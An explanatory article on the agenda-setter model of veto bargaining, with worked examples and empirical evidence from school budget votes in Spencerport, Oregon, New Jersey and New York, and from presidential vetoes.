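# Agenda-setter advantage over players who can only veto

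## The proposer, the veto holder and the status quo

Agenda-setter advantage is the gain a party gets from being the only one allowed to write a proposal when the other side can only accept or reject it. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in public budgets, legislatures and bargaining experiments. The central result is that, under certain conditions, the proposer gets nearly all the gains and the veto holder ends up about as well off as if it had rejected the proposal.

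School budgets in New York State are an everyday example. In May 2026, the school board of Spencerport, a district with 3,425 students, proposed a budget that would raise the tax levy (the total that the district collects in local taxes) by 4.7%. Voters could only approve or reject it, and they rejected it by 798 votes to 745 (*School budget votes bring defeats razor thin margins and board shakeups*, 2026). The board then proposed a second budget, which cut the levy increase to 2.8% and removed $863,000 of spending on staff, supplies, technology, athletics and clubs (WXXI News, *Spencerport schools revise budget, hold community vote June 16*, 2026). It passed on June 16 with 63.2% in favor (Evans and Moule, *Spencerport school district budget approved by voters*, 2026).

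State law settled what a second refusal would have meant. Under the statute in the New York State Senate's *Vote on school district budgets*, the board prepares the budget and may put it to the voters at most twice. After that the board must adopt a contingency budget, and the companion statute, the New York State Senate's *Levy of tax for certain purposes without vote; contingency budget* (2019), forbids that budget to raise the levy above the previous year's. So in June the people of Spencerport were choosing between an increase of 2.8% and no increase at all. Some of them may have wanted 1.5%, but the ballot had no place to say so. (The law does leave voters a way to submit separate propositions. The budget itself comes from the board.)

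Voters rarely reject a budget, but it does happen. Voters in Randolph, another New York district, turned down a revised budget the same month, and the Post-Journal's *Randolph voters defeat budget in revote* (2026) reported that the district would run on an austerity budget for the year. *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), from the state teachers' union NYSUT, counted 645 budgets that passed in May and 29 that failed. Of those 29, 14 needed 60% of the vote because they exceeded a state limit on the levy. It is unclear from this passage rate who gains from the arrangement, because boards would win most of their votes whether they asked for what the typical voter wants or for the most that voters will accept.

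### The terms

The school board here is the *setter*, the only party that decides what goes to a vote. "Proposer" and "drafter" mean the same thing. The voters are the *veto holder*, whose consent the setter needs but who cannot propose or amend. The *status quo*, written q, is what happens if the proposal fails. Despite its name, it need not be how things stand today. In New York, for example, if voters reject the budget, the levy in the new one cannot exceed last year's.

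Researchers who study budgets call the status quo the "reversion," and it can be much harsher than New York's. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, described Oregon school districts where the reversion was too low to run the schools. In some, a failed vote closed the schools for several months.

A party's *ideal point* is the outcome it likes best. The setter's is s and the veto holder's is v. Preferences are *single-peaked* when the possible outcomes lie along a line and a party likes them less the further they are from its ideal point in either direction. Preferences over budgets are usually single-peaked, but not always. A parent's preferences might have two peaks if the parent likes a generous school budget best but prefers the lowest budget to a middling one, because the child would go to private school in either case. Romer and Rosenthal, whose 1978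 article *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* founded this line of work, therefore expected single-peaked preferences mainly where families have few alternatives to the public schools.

The *acceptance set* contains every outcome that the veto holder likes at least as well as the status quo. Suppose a voter most prefers a 2% levy increase and judges any other figure only by its distance from 2%. If refusal brings 0%, she will accept anything from 0% to 4%. If refusal brings 1%, she will accept only 1% to 3%. A setter who wants the largest possible increase will propose 4% in the first case, leaving the voter as well off as if nothing had passed.

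Reading the two Spencerport votes this way gives only a rough guess that the decisive voter's acceptance set ended somewhere between 2.8% and 4.7%, because conditions changed between the votes. Turnout rose from 1,543 in May to more than 2,500 in June, and by June the district had learned how much state aid it would get.

The *surplus* is the total gain over the status quo that the parties can get from an agreement. The *setter's advantage* is how much better the setter does, and how much worse the veto holder does, than if the veto holder could also make proposals.

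The outcome depends on procedure as much as on preferences. Under a *closed rule*, voters can only accept or reject a proposal as it stands. Under an *open rule*, others may amend it before the final vote. With an open rule, someone in Spencerport could have moved to replace 4.7% with 2%. *Gatekeeping* is the separate power to keep a subject from coming to a vote at all. A New York school board has little gatekeeping power over the annual budget because the law requires the board to present one.

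Many settings share this structure, in which one party makes another a *take-it-or-leave-it offer*, a proposal that the other can accept or refuse but not change. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, a review of the field by Cameron and McCarty (2004), lists a bill that a president may veto, a treaty that a legislature may reject but not modify, a committee's bill that reaches the floor under a closed rule, and a regulation that a court may strike down. The rules around the offer differ between settings. For example, a legislature may be able to override the veto, or the proposer may be able to make a second offer.

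### Reasoning from the last move to the first

In the simplest version of the problem, a setter and a veto holder divide 100 dollars. The setter proposes a split. If the veto holder accepts, each gets their share, and if not, both get nothing. Each cares only about their own money and knows the same is true of the other, and they play only once.

Game theorists solve this by *backward induction*, which means working out the last move first and using the result to work out the move before it. The veto holder moves last. A veto holder offered 30 gets 30 by accepting and 0 by refusing, and so accepts. The veto holder also accepts 10 or 1 for the same reason, and is indifferent only when offered 0.

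The setter can also follow this reasoning. Since every positive offer will pass, the setter offers the smallest positive amount. If offers must be in whole dollars, that is $1, and the setter keeps $99.

If the money can be divided into ever smaller amounts, there is no smallest positive offer, because half of any positive offer would also pass. Modelers therefore assume that an indifferent veto holder accepts, so the setter offers 0 and keeps 100. Romer and Rosenthal made the same assumption about their voters and said that it was arbitrary and did not matter.

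The veto holder might try to escape by announcing in advance that any offer below 40 will meet with a refusal. If the setter believed this, the setter would offer 40. But when an offer of 10 actually arrives, carrying out the threat costs the veto holder 10 and brings nothing in return, so a setter who reasons backward will not believe it. Game theorists call a set of strategies that passes this test at every stage of a game a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, and it is the solution that Cameron and McCarty used for vetoes. (Real people quite often do refuse low offers, which counts against the assumption that they care only about their own money.)

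Two changes to the game help show where the advantage comes from. In the first, the veto holder gets $30 and the setter gets nothing if the offer is refused. The surplus is now $70, since the veto holder would get $30 of the $100 even without a deal. The veto holder rejects anything under $30, so the setter offers $30 and keeps $70. The veto holder now gets $30 instead of nothing, but that is only what refusal would have paid, so the setter still takes the whole surplus.

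Second, if the two people in the original game trade places, the 100 dollars (or 99 of them) go to the person who got nothing before. Their tastes and intelligence haven't changed, so the whole gain comes from the right to draft. If a coin toss decided who drafts, each would get 50 dollars on average. Compared with that average, the setter's advantage is 50 dollars.

### Where the idea came from

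Economists modeled voting well before they added an agenda setter to their models. Their benchmark was the *median voter*, the person with as many voters wanting a larger budget as wanting a smaller one. If preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's ideal budget defeats any alternative in a majority vote. If the alternative is larger, the median voter and everyone who wants less form a majority against it. If it is smaller, the median voter and everyone who wants more do. Romer and Rosenthal traced the result to work by Howard Bowen in 1943 and Duncan Black in 1958.

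The result implies that the median voter's ideal point would win if it came to a vote, but it doesn't specify who would propose it. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that economists usually assumed two candidates for office, each of whom has to promise the median voter's favorite budget or lose to the other, but seldom modeled this competition. Where the competition exists, the status quo should make no difference to the outcome, because voters who dislike one proposal can reject it and wait for a better one from someone else. When only one party may propose, voters have no other proposer to wait for.

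The economist William Niskanen had made a similar point about government departments. A department offers the legislature a whole program in exchange for a whole budget, rather than selling by the unit as a shop does. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) argued that this puts the department, or "bureau," in the position of a monopolist who makes an all-or-nothing offer, an insight he credited to Gordon Tullock. Niskanen also assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest budget possible, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it.

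In Niskanen's numerical example, the first unit of a service is worth about 200 to the public and each further unit is worth 1 less, while the cost of producing another unit gradually rises. A competitive industry would supply 100 units, and its customers would be better off by 5,000. The bureau supplies about 167 units for a budget of 19,444. That budget equals the total value of those units to the public, so the public is no better off than it would be with no service.

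The bureau spends the missing 5,000 on extra output rather than keeping it, and the last units it produces cost 158 each but are worth only 33. Its suppliers gain 3,472, compared with 1,250 under competition, but suppliers and the public together gain only a little over half of what they would under competition. The setter's power therefore reduces the total gain here, whereas in the 100-dollar game it only moves money from one person to the other.

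In 1971 Niskanen expanded the argument into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, which concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsor, the legislature that funds them. The theory was weak in its treatment of the sponsor. According to *The synergy of practice and theory*, a 2013 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, the book starts with passive sponsors and gives them a more active role only later, and Niskanen modified his views in important ways in 1975.

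Conybeare objected in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the result holds only for a bureau with perfect price discrimination, meaning one that can charge the sponsor the most it would pay for each unit. I think this is the more basic difficulty.

A bureau can do that only if it knows what the sponsor would pay, just as the setter in the 100-dollar game has to know which offers will pass.

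Romer and Rosenthal applied the idea of an all-or-nothing offer, previously used for government offices, to ballot votes. In their model, only one group, the setter, can make proposals, and voters choose between its proposal and the status quo. The law fixes the status quo, for example at zero spending or last year's level, and the setter cannot change it. Like Niskanen, they assumed that the setter wants to spend as much as possible. They had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town, so the model does not depend on bad faith.

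The assumption seems to fit some districts better than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley later studied 544 New York school districts and found that the large ones behaved more like budget-maximizers, while proposals in the small ones came closer to what the median voter wanted.

With a single setter, the status quo goes from being irrelevant to being one of the main things that decide the outcome. The worse it is for the voters, the more they will accept to avoid it. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged that this result came from a simplified model, with one vote, full turnout, no deals between voters, and a setter who knows everyone's preferences. They also asked whether the outcome would return to the median voter's ideal point if other groups could compete for the setter's position, or whether some of the monopoly power would survive, but they did not have an answer.

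Twelve years later, Rosenthal (1990) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. He argued that predicting any outcome requires specifying what the setter and the voters want, the rules, how far ahead the voters look, and who knows what.

This work led to the claim that the drafter takes most of the surplus and a party that can only veto gets its status-quo payoff. The claim holds fully in the 100-dollar game, but only because the two players want opposite things, the setter knows what the veto holder will accept, the offer is final, and both players care only about money. Each condition has to be examined separately to see how much of the claim still holds without it. Spencerport did not meet all the conditions, because its board misjudged what the voters would accept in May and the law gave it a second try in June.

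## How a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal is decided

In the 100-dollar game, every dollar the setter gains comes from the veto holder, but in most budget votes the two sides share some interests. A school board that wants to spend a lot and a town that wants to spend a moderate amount would both rather have a moderate budget than closed schools. They disagree only about how much more to spend. Romer and Rosenthal's model therefore places the possible outcomes along a line, and the result depends on where the status quo and each side's preferred outcome lie on it.

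### The setter's best proposal

In Cameron and McCarty's version, each party judges an outcome only by its distance from the one it prefers, like the voter who wanted a 2% levy increase. The veto holder's loss from an outcome x is |x − v| and the setter's is |x − s|, where the bars mean distance in either direction. If the veto holder refuses, its loss is |q − v|, so it accepts any proposal x for which |x − v| is no larger.

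If the status quo lies below the veto holder's ideal point, refusal leaves it v − q short. It will put up with an overshoot of the same size, which makes the highest acceptable outcome v + (v − q), or 2v − q. The acceptance set therefore runs from q to 2v − q, with v in the middle. (If q lies above v, the set runs from 2v − q up to q.)

Suppose the decisive voter in a town wants to spend v = 40 and the board wants to spend s = 100. If a failed vote would bring spending of q = 10, the voter accepts anything from 10 to 70. The board likes 70 best of these, so it proposes 70 and the budget passes. By the same reasoning, the outcome is the smaller of s and 2v − q whenever q < v < s. The table gives the outcome for several cases, all with v = 40.

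| Setter's ideal (s) | Status quo (q) | Voter accepts | Outcome | Voter's loss if the vote fails | Voter's loss at the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 (no change) | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 to 70 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

If the setter's ideal point lies inside the acceptance set, the setter proposes it and it passes, as in the last row. If the ideal point lies outside the set, but the set contains something the setter prefers to the status quo, the setter proposes the edge nearest that point, as in the top three rows. If the set contains nothing the setter prefers to the status quo, nothing passes. For example, when the status quo is 60, the voter would like to cut spending to 40, but only the board can propose a cut, and it prefers 60 to any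 cut she would accept.

When a proposal at the edge of the acceptance set passes, a party with only a veto ends up exactly as well off as if it had refused. Any other proposal that passes leaves it better off, although people often summarize the theory as if none did. When nothing passes, the veto holder also gets its status-quo payoff, but the setter gains nothing either. When the board wants 60 instead of 100, the voter ends up 20 away from her ideal instead of 30, because the board doesn't want to go further. Cameron and McCarty noted that games about dividing a sum of money resemble only the edge case and lack the other two, so the 100-dollar game makes the veto holder's position look worse than it often is.

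The setter gets its ideal point whenever the veto holder's ideal point is at least halfway from the status quo to the setter's. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) places the status quo at 0 and the setter's ideal point at 1, and the bargaining problem becomes trivial once the veto holder's expected ideal point reaches one half. This case cannot arise in the main version of Romer and Rosenthal's model, where the setter always wants to spend more. Later in the article, they allow for it by giving the setter a preferred budget, and they observe that a group able to pass a larger budget than it wants can also pass the one it wants.

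If a unit of distance counts the same for both parties, we can also compare their gains. With s = 100 and q = 10, refusal leaves the voter 30 from her ideal and the board 90 from its own. If the board proposes 70 and the voter accepts, each is 30 away, so the board gains 60 and the voter gains nothing. If the voter could propose, she would choose 40, which the board would prefer to 10, and each would gain 30. The right to draft is worth 30 to the board and leaves the voter 30 worse off. With s = 60, it is worth only 20 to the board, because the two ideals are closer together.

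The exact form of the loss matters little if it is symmetric. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* and *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) both use squared distance, and a veto holder who knows its own ideal point still accepts anything up to twice that ideal when the status quo is 0. Lopsided preferences change what the voter accepts. If her ideal is 40, the status quo is 10, and she minds each dollar of overspending twice as much as each dollar of underspending, she accepts only up to 55, and the board gets 15 less than if she minded both equally.

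All of this assumes that the setter looks ahead. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller, 2017) compares a setter who does so with a legislature that simply passes the bill it likes best. In the example with s = 100 and q = 10, a setter without foresight would propose 100 and the veto player would refuse, leaving both at 10 although both would have preferred 40 or 60. A setter with foresight proposes 70, or slightly less to make sure the proposal is accepted. This avoids the waste, but nearly all of the benefit goes to the setter.

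### Why a worse status quo helps the setter

In the table, lowering the status quo from 30 to 10 makes refusal worse for the voter and raises the approved budget from 50 to 70. Lowering it to 0 raises the budget to 80.

Romer and Rosenthal proved that this holds for a whole electorate when voters' preferences are single-peaked and the status quo and the proposal draw on the same taxes. Suppose a budget of 70 would win against a status quo of 30. Anyone who prefers 70 to 30 has an ideal point above 30, and therefore likes 10 even less than 30. So everyone who votes for 70 when refusal means 30 will also vote for it when refusal means 10. With the lower status quo, the setter can still pass 70, and perhaps a larger budget.

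This led them to a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical": a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. If the board needs approval for every dollar, the status quo is 0 and the voter who wants 40 gets 80. If the board may levy 30 without approval, the status quo is 30 and she gets 50. If it may levy 40, she gets exactly what she wants. If it may levy 70, it would impose the full amount, but she would still be better off than with 80, because 70 is 30 above her ideal rather than 40.

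The voter's right to refuse all spending hurts her because no taxes also means no schools, and the board can make that the only alternative to its proposal. Not everyone would gain from a higher status quo, since a resident who wants to spend 80 does best when it is 0. In Oregon, the amount that boards could levy without a vote varied widely between districts, which let Romer and Rosenthal test the argument.

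They drew a warning from it about *zero-base budgeting*, the practice of building each program's budget from zero instead of from last year's figure. A bill before Congress, the Government Economy and Spending Reform Act of 1976, would have required new authorization for federal programs at least every five years, along with a zero-base review of each, to get rid of outdated programs. Most critics agreed with that aim but worried about the workload, and about letting funding for programs such as national defense or the federal courts fall to zero while they awaited review.

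Romer and Rosenthal objected that a zero base could increase the agencies' power over programs that most legislators want to keep. Suppose the legislature wants to spend 40 on a program and the agency wants 100. The budget stays at 40 if the status quo is last year's budget of 40, but the agency can get 80 if the status quo is zero.

Zero-base budgeting works as intended for a program that has outlived its use. If the legislature now wants to spend only 5 and last year's budget was 60, an agency that controls the proposal can keep 60 under the old rule but can get only 10 from a base of zero. The case for the reform therefore depends on how many programs are of each kind, and on whether the agency really controls the proposal. A committee with the time and the will to rewrite the agency's request would remove most of the danger. Romer and Rosenthal expected trouble mainly where committees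 had become lax because they were swamped by reviews or distracted by a crisis. They also said this part of the argument went beyond their formal model.

The position of the status quo can also make a veto useful in only one direction. Suppose Congress is the setter, the president holds the veto, and spending will be 10 if no bill passes. If the president wants 40 and Congress wants 100, the threat of a veto brings spending down to 70. If their wishes are reversed, the president accepts anything from 10 to 190, so Congress proposes its own ideal of 40 and gets it. The president wants more, but a veto would reduce spending to 10. In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, Kiewiet and McCubbins found this pattern in annual spending bills. The veto helped presidents restrain Congress when presidents wanted to spend less, but was not an effective way to get more.

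### Which voter decides

So far a single voter has represented the whole town. This works when every voter prefers the budget closer to her ideal point and the status quo is a point on the line. A voter then prefers 70 to 10 if her ideal point is above 40, the midpoint, so a majority will prefer 70 whenever the median voter does.

Romer and Rosenthal used the example of a bridge to show what happens when the value of the status quo to voters doesn't depend on the cost of the proposal. A highway department proposes to replace an old bridge with a new one, paid for by a special assessment. Construction would destroy the old bridge. The department wants to spend as much as possible and needs two of three votes. The status quo is the old bridge, which the voters keep if the proposal fails.

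The original example shows the voters' preferences as curves without numbers, so the numbers here are invented to make the point easier to follow. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would ideally spend 20, 30 and 50. A new bridge built for a voter's ideal amount is worth 100 to that voter. Each unit of spending above or below the ideal reduces that value by 1 for voter 1, 2 for voter 2 and 5 for voter 3. The old bridge is worth the same to all three.

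| Worth of the old bridge | Most that voter 1 accepts | Most that voter 2 accepts | Most that voter 3 accepts | Spending that passes | Decisive voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 120 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 2 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 58 | 3 |
| 70 | 50 | 45 | 56 | 50 | 1 |

The department wants the largest amount that two voters will accept. The decisive voter, who sets that limit, changes with the condition of the old bridge. In Romer and Rosenthal's figure, voter 2 is decisive when the old bridge is very poor. As its condition improves, the decisive voter becomes 1, then 3, then 2 again, and finally 1. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that Niskanen and others had been wrong to expect the group with middling demand to be decisive in general.

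In the first row, the department gets 80 although no voter wants to spend more than 50, so all three would vote for a smaller bridge if anyone could propose one. Romer and Rosenthal contrasted this result with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the condition of the old bridge can affect whether to replace it but not how large the new one should be.

Letting only one party make proposals can prevent endless revotes. Suppose the old bridge is worth 91. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a new bridge for 28 to the old one, voters 2 and 3 prefer spending 30 to spending 28, and voters 1 and 3 prefer the old bridge to spending 30. Each option loses to another, so if anyone may propose, a majority can always overturn the latest decision. If only the department may propose, the voters choose once and the matter is settled.

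### Influence without vetoes

When a better proposal is available, a setter who knows the acceptance set never makes one that will fail. In the example with s = 100 and q = 10, the veto holder therefore never refuses anything, but the veto still lowers the outcome from 100 to 70. When the setter wants only 60, the veto again goes unused, and it doesn't change the outcome. Cameron and McCarty concluded that the extent of veto power cannot be inferred from how often vetoes occur.

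The number of vetoes can also vary while the outcome stays the same. If the status quo is 60 and the legislature wants 100, it might pass no bill, or it might pass one for show that the president then vetoes. Spending stays at 60 either way. Miller called a bill that is sure to fail a "futile choice."

Counts of American presidential vetoes can be misleading because they give trivial and important bills equal weight. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, reported that presidents vetoed only about 2% of enactments between 1945 and 1992, but as many as 20% of the very important ones when one party held the presidency and the other controlled Congress. Most vetoes concerned trivial matters. In June 1947, for example, President Truman vetoed both the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the century's major labor laws, and a bill for the relief of the guardian of a minor named Hunter Hoagland.

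Most vetoes that do occur need an explanation from outside this model, such as Congress misjudging what the president will accept. The influence described here comes from what Cameron called "the power of anticipated response" in *Models of Veto Bargaining* (2010), a book chapter first printed in 2000.

Measuring this influence requires comparing the outcome with what the setter would have done without a veto. That is hard for the United States because, as Cameron pointed out, every president has had the veto. The content of bills is also hard to measure, and a change of president alters more than the likelihood of a veto. The argument that unused vetoes matter therefore rests more on the logic of the model than on direct measurement.

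### When others can override the veto

A US president's veto fails if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override it. To keep the model simple, researchers usually treat Congress as a single chamber and add one more party, the *override player*, who is the last legislator whose vote Congress needs for an override. In *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and Gibson (2020) described how to find this legislator. If the president wants low spending and legislators are ordered from the lowest ideal point to the highest, the override player is the one a third of the way up from the low end.

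Congress now has two ways to pass a bill, and it chooses the one that takes it closer to its own ideal point. Suppose again that Congress wants 100, the president wants 40 and the status quo is 10. If the override player wants 30, that legislator accepts bills only up to 50, while the president accepts them up to 70, so Congress satisfies the president and passes 70. If the override player wants 50, Congress can ignore the president and pass 90. In general, if o is the override player's ideal point, q is below both v and o, and s is above both, the outcome is min(s, max(2v − q, 2o − q)).

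A policy of 90 is 50 away from the president's ideal, compared with 30 for the status quo. A veto that others can override therefore doesn't guarantee the president even the status-quo payoff.

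## School budget referendums as a test of the model

Testing the model requires places that differ in their status quo but are otherwise alike. If the status quo were last year's budget, towns that value schooling more would have both a higher status quo and a higher budget, so comparing them with other towns would not reveal the effect of the power to propose. Oregon in the 1970s came closer to meeting this requirement.

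An Oregon school district could levy a certain amount each year without a vote and needed the voters' approval for anything more. Romer and Rosenthal gave that amount, with some simplification, as

E(Q) = BASE × 1.06^(t − 1916)

where t is the current year and BASE depends on what the district spent in 1916. A base of $10,000 would have grown to about $246,500 by 1971. In many districts the amount was zero. It did not depend on current spending, and the board could not change it.

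If other groups can also make proposals, two towns with similar incomes, taxes and families should spend about the same whatever their status quo. If only the board can propose, and it wants the largest budget it can get, the outcome is 2v − q, so the town with the lower status quo should spend more.

Where the status quo is already above what the median voter wants, a budget-maximizing board should hold no vote and spend everything it is allowed to. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), looking back on the Oregon research in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, reported that districts that held no vote spent over 99% of their limit. A board that served the median voter would rarely land exactly on its limit. It would spend less if the limit was too high for that voter and call a vote if it was too low. (Votes take money and effort, though, so a board might not bother to call one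 over a small shortfall.)

### The threat of closed schools

*Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) and *Asymmetric information and agenda control* (Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) compared spending across Oregon districts. Economists usually explained such spending by what a typical household would want, given its income and taxes. Ladha and colleagues, who summarized and extended both studies, reported that adding the status quo improved the explanation significantly.

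The researchers allowed for a threshold, the amount per student that a district needs to keep its schools open. Below it, refusal closes the schools whether the status quo is $50 or $150, so the board's threat should be equally strong in both cases. Ladha and colleagues estimated the threshold and its effect from 111 districts that voted in 1971 on budgets for the following school year. Their equation for a district's first proposal was, apart from error terms,

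ln E = β₀ + β₁ ln(income) + β₂ ln(tax price) + β₃ ln(students per family) + θ₁H + θ₂ ln Z

E is proposed spending per student as voters perceive it. The tax price is the amount a household pays when spending per student rises by a dollar, and it averaged 38 cents. H is 1 if the status quo is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above. Z equals the status quo when the status quo is above the threshold, and is constant when it is below.

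| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (β₁) | 0.762 | 0.189 | 10% more income goes with 7.5% more spending |
| Tax price (β₂) | −0.367 | 0.052 | a 10% higher price goes with 3.4% less spending |
| Students per family (β₃) | −0.242 | 0.082 | 10% more students go with 2.3% less spending |
| Status quo below the threshold (θ₁) | 0.134 | 0.047 | 14.3% more spending than just above it |
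| Status quo above the threshold (θ₂) | 0.186 | 0.087 | a 10% higher status quo goes with 1.8% more spending |
| Threshold | $211 | $39 | status quo per student at which schools can just open |
| Share of state aid that voters overlook | 0.975 | 0.202 | voters act as if there were almost no aid |
| Effect of a board's error on the vote | −5.378 | 2.001 | asking for too much loses votes |
| Learning after a defeat | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0 means no correction, 1 full correction |

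The jump of 14.3% at the threshold fits a monopoly setter and is hard to explain under open competition. Above the threshold, however, spending rose with the status quo, whereas a setter who knows exactly what voters will accept should get less as the status quo rises. By these estimates, a district with a status quo of about $434 would spend as much as one whose schools would close. Romer and Rosenthal argued in 1979 that when turnout is uncertain, a higher status quo could push the proposal either way, so the rise in spending neither refutes the model nor supports it. The Oregon budgets therefore support the claim that boards benefit from the threat of closure more strongly than they support the smooth formula 2v − q.

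### State aid that voters overlooked

The state gave the districts in this sample an average of $229 per student. Voters seem to have approved the local spending they would have wanted without this money, and the board then spent the aid on top of that. On average, this made proposed budgets about 30% larger. Economists use the term "flypaper effect" for governments' tendency to spend grants rather than use them to lower taxes.

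Overlooking the aid also made rejecting the budget look worse than it was. Suppose a district could levy $100 per student without a vote and received $229 per student from the state. If the vote failed, it would still have $329 per student, enough to open the schools. A voter who didn't know about the aid would see only $100 and expect the schools to close, so the board could benefit from a false threat. Ladha and colleagues calculated that nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold if voters had taken the aid fully into account.

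They inferred this ignorance from budgets and votes, without asking voters what they knew. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986, found, in contrast to the earlier work, that large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. It agreed with that work about the threat, finding that large districts relied on low status quos and implied school closures to get more spending than voters wanted.

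### Failed votes and second tries

A board that knew exactly what voters would accept would win every vote with barely more than 50%. In the 1971 sample, 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. The average first vote was about 53.5% in favor.

Ladha and colleagues attributed the failures partly to boards' mistakes. A board that asks for too much, given its district's income, taxes and status quo, should get fewer votes, and the estimates supported this. In an average district, where the proposed budget was $957 per student, asking for $50 too much would lower the expected Yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%. Most errors were smaller. A typical one would put the proposal at $917 or $1,000 instead of $957.

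Most boards that lost the first vote cut their proposed budgets by little or nothing. Of the 42 districts that lost, 16 proposed the same budget again, 3 proposed slightly more, and only 10 cut the proposal by more than 2%. The learning estimate in the table is no larger than its standard error, so it gives no real evidence that boards adjusted to defeat. The sample was small, but Ladha and colleagues doubted that more data would reveal an effect of much importance.

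Boards may have had a good reason to resubmit the same budget. In a Michigan district that the economist Daniel Rubinfeld studied, voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one when turnout rose, especially among women with school-age children. The possibility that schools would close seems to have brought out the people with the most to lose. If Oregon's boards expected the same, it was sensible to repeat a proposal, and boards that made no cuts may still have learned from the first vote.

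### Could demand for schooling explain the pattern?

The Oregon equation includes income, tax price and the number of students, but voters in different towns may value schools differently for other reasons. A town that had attracted many young families since 1916 might have a small base for its current size and residents who strongly want good schools. It would have a low status quo and high spending even if its board did exactly what the median voter wanted.

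Other differences in taste would bias the test against the setter model. A town that spent heavily in 1916 and still valued schooling highly would have both a high status quo and a large budget. Voters could also adopt a new tax base for their district, and those who cared most about schools were probably the most willing to do so. Either could explain why spending rose with the status quo in districts above the threshold, and could hide a real setter effect there.

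Gradual differences in taste are a less natural explanation for a jump at the point where schools would close. Still, the researchers had to estimate that point from the same budgets.

A change in the rules offers a better test because a town's preferences rarely change overnight. In 1989, 100 of Oregon's 303 districts had no tax base and had to ask voters for a levy every year (Education Week, 1989). In May 1987, 55.5% of the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment to prevent school closures (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*). Under this "safety net," a district whose levy failed could keep collecting what its voters had last approved. Nineteen districts used the safety net after defeats that August, and another 18 did so after votes on September 15 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, 1987).

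The amendment raised the status quo from an amount often at or near zero to at least the previous year's spending, without adjustment for inflation. If boards had been benefiting from a low status quo, their power should have fallen. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) tested this in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the amendment sharply limited boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the status quo. Lasting differences in taste between towns can't easily explain such a change. But the new rule reached every district at once, so other events in the state during those years might have contributed to it.

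Oregonians were less willing to give boards more room to tax. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)* shows that 58.9% of voters rejected a measure that would have given districts updated tax bases. Under it, boards could have raised their tax rates by up to 6% a year without a vote. One possible reason is that the safety net had already removed the danger of closure, so voters had less to gain from a higher status quo. The period useful for testing the model ended in November 1990, when voters passed a property tax measure that effectively ended local control of school finance (Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022) describes the consequences).

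### What a refusal was worth in New Jersey

*Property Taxes and Politicians* (Barr and Dee, 2016) used over 3,600 New Jersey elections to compare school budgets that narrowly failed with budgets that narrowly passed. This is another way to account for hidden differences in voters' tastes. A district where 49.9% vote Yes should be much like one where 50.1% do, so any sudden difference in taxes between them should come from the budget's rejection.

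They found that rejecting a budget lowered property taxes by $180 per pupil, or 1.7%. The effect was small compared with closing a school system, partly because of what happened after a rejection. The budget went to the town's governing body, which could order cuts or approve it unchanged. If it ordered cuts, the district could appeal to the state education commissioner (Education Week, *N.J. Voters Resoundingly Reject Property-Tax Hikes*, 1990).

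The 1.7% cut also gives a rough idea of how far the boards in these close votes exceeded what voters wanted. In the model, a voter who is indifferent between two tax levels has an ideal point halfway between them, so if voters foresaw the cut correctly, a board that barely won was asking for less than 1% more than the decisive voter's ideal. Because the cut was so small, the voters' veto had little force in New Jersey, and the board also had little to threaten voters with.

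The tax cuts generally didn't last, because turnout and support for school spending rose after a defeat. But Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues found in *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* that in New York, defeating a budget made a defeat the next year neither more nor less likely.

### Do boards want the largest possible budget?

Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged that an elected board might propose less spending than it wants in order to be reelected. But they suggested that, because running for a school board takes time and money, only people with a strong interest in schools may run, so members would not need to fear a challenger who wants to spend less.

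The study of 544 New York districts in 1975–76 used the size of the Yes vote to test whether school boards seek as much money as possible or propose what the median voter wants. If voters rejected a board's proposal, a contingency budget kept the schools running, though perhaps without extras such as interscholastic sports, so boards could not threaten to close them. A board that wants as much as possible should win narrowly everywhere, while one that proposes what the median voter wants should win easily if voters want similar amounts, because most of them will prefer that proposal to the contingency budget.

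The average first vote was 63% in favor, which suggests that many boards asked for less than they could have gotten. The expected Yes vote fell from 65% in a district with 500 students to 50% in one with 6,873 and 43.7% in one with 20,000. This is why large districts looked more like budget maximizers. But voters in large districts also tend to disagree more about spending, which would make votes closer even if every board served the median voter. Romer and colleagues concluded that this disagreement was probably the main reason size mattered. They couldn't fully separate the two explanations because they couldn't measure the status quo in districts that passed their budgets.

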